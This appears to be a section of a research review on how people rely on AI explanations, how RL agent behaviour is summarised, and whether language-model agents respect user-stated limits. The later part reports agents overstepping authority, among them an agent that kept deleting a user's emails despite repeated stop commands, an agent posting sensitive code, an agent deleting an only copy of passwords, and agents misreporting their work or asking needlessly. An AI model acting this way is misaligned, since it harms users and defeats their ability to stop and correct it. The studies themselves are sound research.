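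This may explain some earlier failures. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its total by listing a figure for each ingredient. Judging those figures is about as hard as judging the whole meal, so the explanation did not save people any effort.

A stricter claim is that explanations help only when they let the user verify the answer. The mazes fit this claim well, because anyone who can follow the highlighted route to an exit without crossing a wall has proof that the exit is right. Highlighted praise doesn't prove that a review is positive, since a negative review can also contain praise. The bone-density highlights could discredit the AI's reasoning without showing what was wrong with the patient. But the mazes were also an unusually favourable test, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake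 and recognising a wall takes no expertise.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

A chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons to believe its answer, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants adopted it in nine of them. Participants said they looked for explanations, sources and contradictions when deciding whether to trust an answer.

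Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. When they came with neither, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The last column below averages participants' accuracy over the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

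| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points, but they also made people more likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to ask further questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a question they would like to ask next, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with one.

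Sources alone reduced both overreliance and underreliance, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. That difference is modest given that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Part of the benefit probably came from distrust of answers without links, since 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for that reason. Such distrust wouldn't help people using a chatbot that always supplies links, good or bad.

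Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, or about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the gap may partly reflect the three questions in which they occurred.

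### Evidence within reach

If people don't open links because checking takes effort, putting the evidence on the same screen should help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims. The AI was wrong about four of them. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Beside each claim, participants could click to open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

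Participants opened the documents far more readily than Kim and colleagues' participants had opened links. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. All participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. A third saw no explanation.

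| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, so explanations did not clearly help people reject wrong verdicts or make them more gullible. People who saw explanations did read less. In the two groups that had them, 55% and 57% opened both documents every time, compared with 83% in the group without. People who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more and the evidence less.

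Every participant had the documents, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the documents explain the low acceptance of wrong verdicts. It was also easy not to accept a verdict, because participants could choose "do more research" without doing any, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer.

The two studies had different results on whether explanations do harm when evidence is available. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Warren and colleagues found no clear increase. Their explanations quoted the documents, which may have made it easier to compare the explanations with the documents, and their participants actually read the documents. An experiment that gave some people links to the evidence and showed others the same evidence on the screen would help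 settle which of these differences matters.

### Should the explanation depend on the user's trust?

The same explanation doesn't suit everyone, because some users need encouragement and others need a warning. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. Participants gave their own answer to each problem, saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. When the doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

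Srinivasan and Thomason varied the AI's explanations according to each participant's trust in it. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing doctors reasons for the answer made their diagnoses worse.

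In a further experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. With adapted explanations, trusting users switched to 42% of its wrong answers, down from 56%.

A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance among trusting users, although it gave them no new information. This suggests that the arguments against the AI's answer worked partly by making people stop and think, and it is evidence against the view that only verifiable answers help. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which similar measures also made people reject more of the good advice. People in that experiment did best with the versions they liked least.

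The benefit for doctors conflicts with the clinician trial, but that benefit was found in groups of only 20 doctors, who learned after every case whether the AI had been right. This rarely happens on a hospital ward. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust well from people's behaviour, so for now a product would have to keep asking its users how much they trust it. It would also withhold counterarguments from some users based on their answers, which some people will find unacceptable in medicine.

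### Who benefits, and in which tasks?

Whether people benefit from working with an AI depends largely on how good they are at the task. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They point to a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They recognised only 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The results for book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fit this idea. Most people could correctly judge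 the reviews the AI got wrong without its help, and explanations of the AI's answer improved their accuracy on those reviews by about 5%.

Explanations seem most likely to expose errors when an answer takes a long time to find but little time to check, and when the user knows enough to check it. This would fit the maze results, where explanations helped most when people found the task hardest. A large maze is laborious to solve, but anyone can see that a route crosses a wall. A fake hotel review, however, is hard to recognise even after somebody has pointed out the suspicious words. Prices, quotations and sums often meet these conditions, but diagnoses mostly don't, and the experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation will protect a patient from a bad prediction.

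Even an easy check can mislead if the system chooses the evidence. Ana's agent took the wedding date from the first of two emails. If it had shown her the sentence containing the date, she could have verified in seconds that the email gave that date, and she would have felt more confident in the wrong flight. To notice the error, she would have needed to see the second email too.

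## How can people learn in advance what a robot or trained agent will do?

Before a passenger gets into a driverless car, she needs to know how it generally drives and when she should be ready to take the wheel. An engineer who supervises robot arms in a factory needs the same kind of knowledge. The passenger can learn little about how the car will behave for the rest of the journey from an explanation of one decision.

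Many such machines learn by reinforcement. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Researchers call any such program an agent, whether or not it contains a language model. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy is usually a neural network, so people cannot understand it just by reading it. They can watch the agent at work, but this may reveal little if, for example, a driverless car spends an hour queueing in traffic. Researchers therefore make policy summaries, which show or describe what an agent does in a small selection of situations.

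### Clips of the moments that matter

A standard way to choose the situations comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. Their method uses numbers that many trained agents already compute. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s,a) is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

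I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Here are some invented values for a driverless car.

| Situation | Brake | Keep going | Change lane | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty motorway | 88 | 90 | 89 | 2 |
| Exit for the destination | 68 | 65 | 90 | 25 |
| Van ahead brakes hard | 78 | −95 | 25 | 173 |
| Lorry ahead brakes hard | 80 | −100 | 30 | 180 |

A self-driving car's choice of action hardly matters on an empty motorway, but when the car is behind a lorry, one action may be safe and another disastrous. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation, scores each situation as it arises by how much the choice of action matters, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each clip includes the moments before and after so that viewers can follow what is going on. Amir and Amir drew five clips of 40 steps each from 50 simulated games.

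If the summary had room for only two clips, it would show the van and the lorry, which are nearly the same scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new situation scores higher. If the summary already contains the exit and the van, the lorry replaces the van and the exit stays.

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three agents that had practised Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries improved on the basic ones for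 the hardest pair, the agents that had practised for 200 and 400 games.

The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on and that viewers mistook this for bad play. Someone who judges a new robot by its first few minutes could make the same mistake. People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. When they compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of practice, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their choice.

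Choosing clips by importance can also give a misleading impression of an agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance scores favour extreme situations, where the agent risks doing very badly. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if two agents act alike in those situations, their summaries may look alike even when one agent is far better overall.

### Knowing when to take control

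*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the value of the best action with the average value of all the actions, rather than with the value of the worst, and calls a situation critical if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the car is driving beside a concrete barrier, where braking is worth 88, continuing ahead is worth 90 and steering into the barrier is worth −100. HIGHLIGHTS gives this situation an importance of 190, more than the braking lorry, although any reasonable driving policy would avoid steering into the barrier. Under the 2018 paper's measure, the lorry scores 77 and the barrier 64, because two of the three actions beside the barrier are fine.

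A viewer can compare the car's critical states with the situations she considers critical. If the car's states don't include having to stop at a red light, the car has failed to learn something basic, and she may decline to ride in it. If she does ride, she can let the car handle situations like those she has seen and be ready to intervene in others.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 60 people and two policies for driving on a simulated motorway, one of which had trained for longer. The two crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the less trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations. For each policy, participants saw either ten critical states, ten random situations or a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely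 to take control from the less trained policy than from the other. They also gave the less trained policy lower trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, which is desirable for the better policy but slightly worrying for the less trained one.

In an earlier experiment, 72 people saw critical states from the video game Pong, and some of the sets contained planted errors. People trusted the agent much less after seeing its paddle make a wrong move. When an important situation was missing from the set, their trust ratings did not fall, and there was only weak evidence that they took control more often. The method depends on people noticing what is missing, which is hard. Almost half of the people who had seen a flawless set would still have taken control in a situation that the agent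 could handle.

### Clips that reveal the agent's goals

In an earlier paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues instead chose clips from which a viewer could infer how a car weighs its goals. A passenger who knows that a car puts safety well ahead of speed can predict what it will do in traffic she has never seen. A clip of an empty road would not show her this, because a cautious car and a pushy one drive alike there. A clip of the car merging beside another is more useful, because a pushy car may speed up and cut in while a cautious one brakes and merges behind.

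The method treats the viewer as someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(goals | clips) ∝ P(goals) × P(clip 1 | goals) × P(clip 2 | goals) × …

Suppose a viewer first thinks the car is equally likely to be pushy or cautious. She expects a pushy car to cut in 80% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time. After one clip of the car cutting in, her belief that it is pushy rises from 50% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. A clip of an empty road would leave her belief at 50%. The method adds the most informative clips one at a time, up to ten.

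People cannot judge the car's path finely enough to rule out every set of goals for which it is slightly less than ideal, as a perfect reasoner would. Huang and colleagues modelled several kinds of less exact viewer. Clips chosen for one of these models helped people anticipate the car significantly better than clips chosen for the perfect reasoner, while the other models brought no clear improvement. Results were best when the clips also covered every driving strategy. Someone who has seen the car cut in may expect it always to do so unless she also sees it brake and merge behind.

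However, people don't always reason about goals. They may instead look for the most similar situation they have seen and expect the same action. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues made summaries suited to each way of thinking and asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine further situations (*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, 2019).

For one group, the agent chose drugs for simulated HIV patients, whose blood tests appeared as bar charts. In this group, 78% of participants described matching similar charts. The group predicted 45% of the actions correctly with summaries designed for matching and 33% with summaries designed for inferring goals, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For the other group, the agent moved across coloured squares, and accuracy was about the same with either type of summary (38% and 37%, with 20% expected from guessing).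 Accuracy did vary with how people reasoned. Those who described working out the agent's goals got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described matching, although only 31 people gave answers clear enough to classify.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people resort to matching when a subject is unfamiliar. If so, clips that reveal goals may help passengers, who know traffic well, more than first-time users of a specialised machine. Designers would have to test this with the intended users, since participants in the same task reasoned differently from one another.

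### Showing weaknesses and priorities

Viewers' understanding of an agent also depends on whether the clips show it doing well or badly. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) select moments by criteria such as how often a situation arises, how consistently the agent chooses one action in it, and whether the agent values it more or less than the situations around it. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. The participants watched three agents play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. The first agent played well. The second was overcautious and reacted to cars from too far away. The third had been penalised so heavily for drowning during training that it never got across the river.

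Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of summary and judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how well it played. Clips of only good moments gave an inaccurate picture of the agents' abilities, while clips of only the worst or rarest moments could make all three agents seem about equally bad. Summaries that mixed common and rare situations did better, though no kind of summary worked for every agent. A summary with one clip of every kind left people the least confident and often wrong.

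Viewers of the third agent thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was the river. However, the scoring understated how well viewers judged the agent. Sequeira and Gervasio measured the need for practice by counting deaths in each part of the game, and this agent never entered the river, so it could not die there. A viewer who correctly named the river would therefore have disagreed with the official answer.

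Reward decomposition shows an agent's priorities directly, whereas viewers of clips have to guess them from what the agent does. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents to estimate each kind of reward separately and choose the action with the highest total. If a car's estimated total for speeding up is 12 points, a bar chart might show that 9 come from going faster, 2 from changing lanes and 1 from being in the right-hand lane. The chart is faithful in an important respect, since the agent uses these numbers to choose its actions.

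Septon and colleagues asked 127 people to rank the priorities of simulated cars and 159 to do the same for Pac-Man agents. The bar charts improved accuracy in both tasks, but choosing situations with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Combining them was no better overall than using the charts alone, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with charts of HIGHLIGHTS situations, 44% with charts of typical situations, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% with typical videos.

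Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured the charts, because participants had to name the priorities that the charts displayed. Success at this task does not establish whether the charts would also help someone predict the car's next move. The method also requires a designer to divide the reward, before training, into parts that mean something to users.

### Summaries in words

A newer approach uses a language model to find patterns in an agent's behavior. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of each agent in simple grid worlds, used fixed rules to turn every observation and action into text, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write a summary. According to one summary, an agent looking for a key follows the wall on its right. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's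 summaries included about 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed about 82% of the points in the model's summaries. None of the students confirmed the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls".

In a study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred text summaries of agents to HIGHLIGHTS videos. But when people had to identify which of three short videos showed the agent described by a summary, the text gave no significant advantage for any of the three agents. For one agent, it made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. Hong and Roth found a similar effect with GPT-4's explanations of its own answers.

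Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for an agent's odd turns. However, the language model had seen only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses. The approach could in principle suit agents built on language models, whose logs are already largely text. A summary of Ana's past bookings might warn her that the agent tends to use the first date it finds, if the summarising model detected the pattern.

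### Movements that give away a goal

A robot working beside someone can also reveal what it is about to do by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can guess it early. The two can conflict, for example when a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups. A straight reach is efficient and predictable, but at first it could be heading for either cup. A reach that swings out to the right takes a longer path but makes the goal obvious sooner.

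In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa compute paths that help an observer recognize a robot's goal early. Their legibility score averages the probability that an observer would give to the true goal at each moment, with more weight on the early moments. The program starts with the most efficient path and bends it to raise the score. Without a limit on how inefficient the path can become, the program could keep exaggerating the movement indefinitely.

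To find a sensible limit for the exaggeration, the researchers showed people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two targets, and asked them to stop the video once they were confident which target it was heading for. The 297 usable responses covered seven versions of the path. Moderate exaggeration led to earlier correct guesses than the direct path, and further exaggeration brought no benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were most confident with moderate exaggeration, and with the most extreme version they were more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither target. Legible motion helps a bystander predict the robot's next movement, but gives little information about its longer-term behaviour.

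### What a few clips cannot show

If a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, there is about a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) that 50 simulated trips will contain no such mistake. No method of choosing clips will show a failure if the recordings don't contain it. Longer simulations would help, but only with failures that can occur in the simulator.

A summary can also omit a failure that did occur. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes steps into the road and the car's software mistakes her for a shadow. Its estimates for braking, continuing and changing lane may then be 88, 90 and 89, the same as on the empty motorway. The importance score is 2, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the clip that the passenger most needs to see. Amir and Amir recognise that poor agents may overlook situations that people consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. This would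 help only if some of the other agents had detected the pedestrian.

Conditions may also change after training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that summarises an agent's behaviour in situations it might meet after such a change, but this too can cover only a sample of what might happen. Sequeira and Gervasio warn that viewers may extrapolate wrongly from what they have seen, and suggest showing the agent's overall performance figures beside the clips. A passenger in a driverless car could then learn from its accident rate how often to expect trouble, and might get some idea from the clips of where to expect it.

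## Do AI agents keep to the limits that users state in words?

Users of an agent built on a language model can tell it in words what to do and what to leave alone. They can do this in a request, in instructions that apply to every task, or in a plan that they edit before the agent starts work.

A request names a goal and perhaps a few limits, and the agent has to guess the rest. Ana's, for example, didn't mention luggage or the other guests. Lasting instructions save users from repeating themselves. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session by reading CLAUDE.md, a text file where users keep directions such as which tests to run. But these files grow, and old rules come to contradict new ones. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules and follows long files less reliably than short ones. If the agent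 writes a plan before acting, the user can see how it has understood her request before any mistake does harm. However, the agent usually writes the plan before seeing everything it will work on, and may depart from it later.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The model processes requests, instruction files and plans as text, together with everything else in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once, to produce its next action. It may misread a limit stated this way, give it less weight than the goal, or no longer have it in the window. An enforced limit, such as a spending cap on Ana's card, doesn't depend on the model because separate software applies it.

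Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. Claude usually follows such instructions, but it can break them in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains text planted to mislead it. Anthropic recommends permission settings or hooks instead. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as just before each action, and can block that action.

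An agent can lose a user's limits during a long session. When the context window fills up, the agent's software replaces much of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. A limit that the user typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it. In Claude Code, the main instruction file survives because the software rereads it afterwards, but instruction files in subfolders drop out until the agent next opens a file there. Hooks are unaffected because they were never in the window.

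Enforced limits work only if software can recognise what it should block. It can block the deletion of an email or a payment above a set sum, but no setting covers "don't embarrass me in front of the wedding guests". Permission prompts, standing rules and automated checks can enforce some limits, but users will still have to put others into words.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described on X how an agent had deleted emails from her inbox without her approval. She was running the agent, OpenClaw, on her Mac mini. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

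*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to delete every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep.

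Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. It kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the agent's processes there. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of emails.

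Yue's precautions were sensible, although she called it a "rookie mistake". She had stated a clear limit and tried the agent out first, but the test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that later lost her instruction. The model probably handled her messages telling it to stop as more text, whereas the operating system can end the agent's process whatever the model produces. If the agent had been given read-only access to her mail account, it could not have changed anything there even after losing the instruction.

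The agent's own account is weak evidence of what happened. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, reports that Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it replied that it did and had violated the rule. Her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given this answer even if the original instruction was no longer in its context window.

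### How often do agents overstep?

Overreach is any action that goes beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it causes further harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures overreach using 44 real cases collected from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, the researchers recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would exceed the instruction. In one case, a user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. When the researchers recreated this case, the agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

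Zhang and colleagues produced another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. The full set of 286 tasks covers ten areas of life and work and 14 kinds of pressure. Each task can be completed without overreach, but nothing blocks the forbidden action. A language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it.

| Source of the pressure | Kinds of pressure |
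| --- | --- |
| The user's instructions or settings | Vague scope; a phrase with two readings; an expired instruction that still seems to apply; conflicting goals; a standing setting that contradicts the request |
| The surroundings, without an attacker | Leftovers from another session; so much material that an early limit gets lost; a tempting item beside the task; a forbidden shortcut that saves steps; outdated documentation; a shift in unwritten social norms; someone without authority who makes a forbidden action sound reasonable |
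| The surroundings, with an attacker | Planted text that orders a forbidden action; a forged policy or approval |

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four recent models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and inside three agent programs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made no overall difference. Overreach was about as common in completed runs (19.1%) as in all runs.

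Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure on the agent was malicious. Agents overstepped users' limits in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. This may be because developers train models to resist planted commands, while a tempting item beside the task doesn't look like an attack. The comparison covers only these two groups, so it doesn't show which of the 14 pressures is the most dangerous.

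They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed her authorisation in one of them. That claim is too strong, because every task in the benchmark derives from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and everyday tasks may be less likely to lead agents to do so. However, the benchmark counts only forbidden actions listed in advance and limits each run to about five minutes, so it would miss failures that build up over a long session.

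Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model and program, and at least one run overreached in 24.3% of these sets of three. If each run had independently carried a 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47% (1 − 0.808³). The same agent therefore tends to repeat its behaviour on the same task. This makes trial runs informative as long as they resemble the real job, but Yue's test inbox did not resemble the real one.

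### Does spelling out the limits help?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents behave better when the request spells out what they may do. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords, and in one run Claude Code deleted everything.

For 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. Without the statement, the share of runs in which the agent overreached rose from 0% to 17.1% with one model in Claude Code, and from 3.9% to 15.8% and 21.1% with two others. But when they also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits seems worthwhile, although the benefit in everyday use may be small and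 the user has to foresee what the agent might do.

The program around the model made a larger difference in their main test of 500 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands had little advantage in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where it averaged 18.1% and the other two programs averaged 19.6% and 19.7%. The two tests used different tasks and models, so a low rate in one may not hold in another.

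*SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark for coding agents, reports overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks. This is close to the 19.2% reported by Zhang and colleagues, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because *SNARE* generates its scenarios to elicit overreach.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that users described on Reddit, whereas benchmarks record only the failures their designers look for. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find the 4,367 in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they hadn't expected or wanted. These posts contained 6,623 separate complaints, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds of failure.

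The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% of complaints, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. The agent misreported what it had done in 10.3% and did work outside the task in 7.5%.

These percentages do not show how often each failure happens. People post about what annoys or surprises them, so overreach that nobody noticed would not appear in the posts. Nearly three quarters of the posts describing failures came from three coding communities. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

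Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure, said which they had experienced, and rated how severe and how noticeable each kind was. How often people had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. Respondents tended to rate more severe failures, such as bypassing a security control or taking a consequential step without asking, as harder to notice (severity and noticeability had a correlation of −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

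The ratings are opinions, since nobody tested whether the participants could detect these failures. Some may have judged a failure serious because it is hard to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who only found it plausible, perhaps because people remember only the failures they caught.

Users who had experienced a failure most often planned to prevent another by changing their instructions. Such changes made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. Users who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Better wording is quick to try and may well help, but the user still has to rely on the model to follow it.

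### Agents that ask too often

An agent could avoid most overreach by checking with its user whenever it was unsure. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. This difference doesn't show that asking prevented overreach. In 68% of the runs with both a question and an overreach, the agent asked only after it had overstepped. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, yet they overstepped at similar rates (17.9% and 19.6%).

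Even if asking accounted for the whole 7.6-point difference, agents would have to consult their users in about 13 extra tasks (1 ÷ 0.076) to prevent one overreach. The benchmark's simulated user answers every question correctly and never gets tired of them. A real user may start approving requests without reading them, as Ana did.

Needless questions are one of the 23 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified. They account for 81 of the complaints, compared with 276 about agents that took consequential steps without asking, and survey participants rated them among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. That rating is reasonable for a single question, but the interruptions add up. One Reddit user wrote that supervising an agent that kept straying from the request took several times longer than doing the work alone. An agent that asks about every step imposes much the same burden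 even when it never strays. Users need an agent that asks about a non-refundable fare but handles a cookie banner itself, and they can't judge whether an agent does this by counting its questions.

### Directing a coding agent without being a programmer

Many people now use coding agents for work they couldn't do themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a language model to infer each user's occupation and whether the session succeeded. Counting only successes with firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, people in software-related occupations succeeded in 34% of sessions where the agent changed code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Some of the latter may well have known how to program.

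Familiarity with the task mattered more. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An accountant who has never programmed can still be rated an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must apply.

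Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The accountant can check whether the totals are right, but she may not notice that the agent also changed a file she never mentioned. Anthropic's measure of success doesn't cover such changes. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their limits.

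### Editing the plan together

For someone who can't read code, a plan in ordinary language may be the best chance to catch a mistake early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, wrote a plan for each task. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the plan's steps, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, and others could do both or neither.

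Editing did not make participants better at judging which plans to trust. In all four groups, they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one only about half the time. They did well when the agent's original plan was good, but in the three tasks where it was flawed, no group judged correctly more than 27% of the time, mostly because people trusted plans that looked plausible.

Editing also made good plans worse on average. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was correct, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened, but 75% of the time when people could edit the plan. Some of the decline in plan quality may come from an unfamiliar format that required exactly one action in each main step. Editing helped with a currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and always failed without help, but still only 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded.

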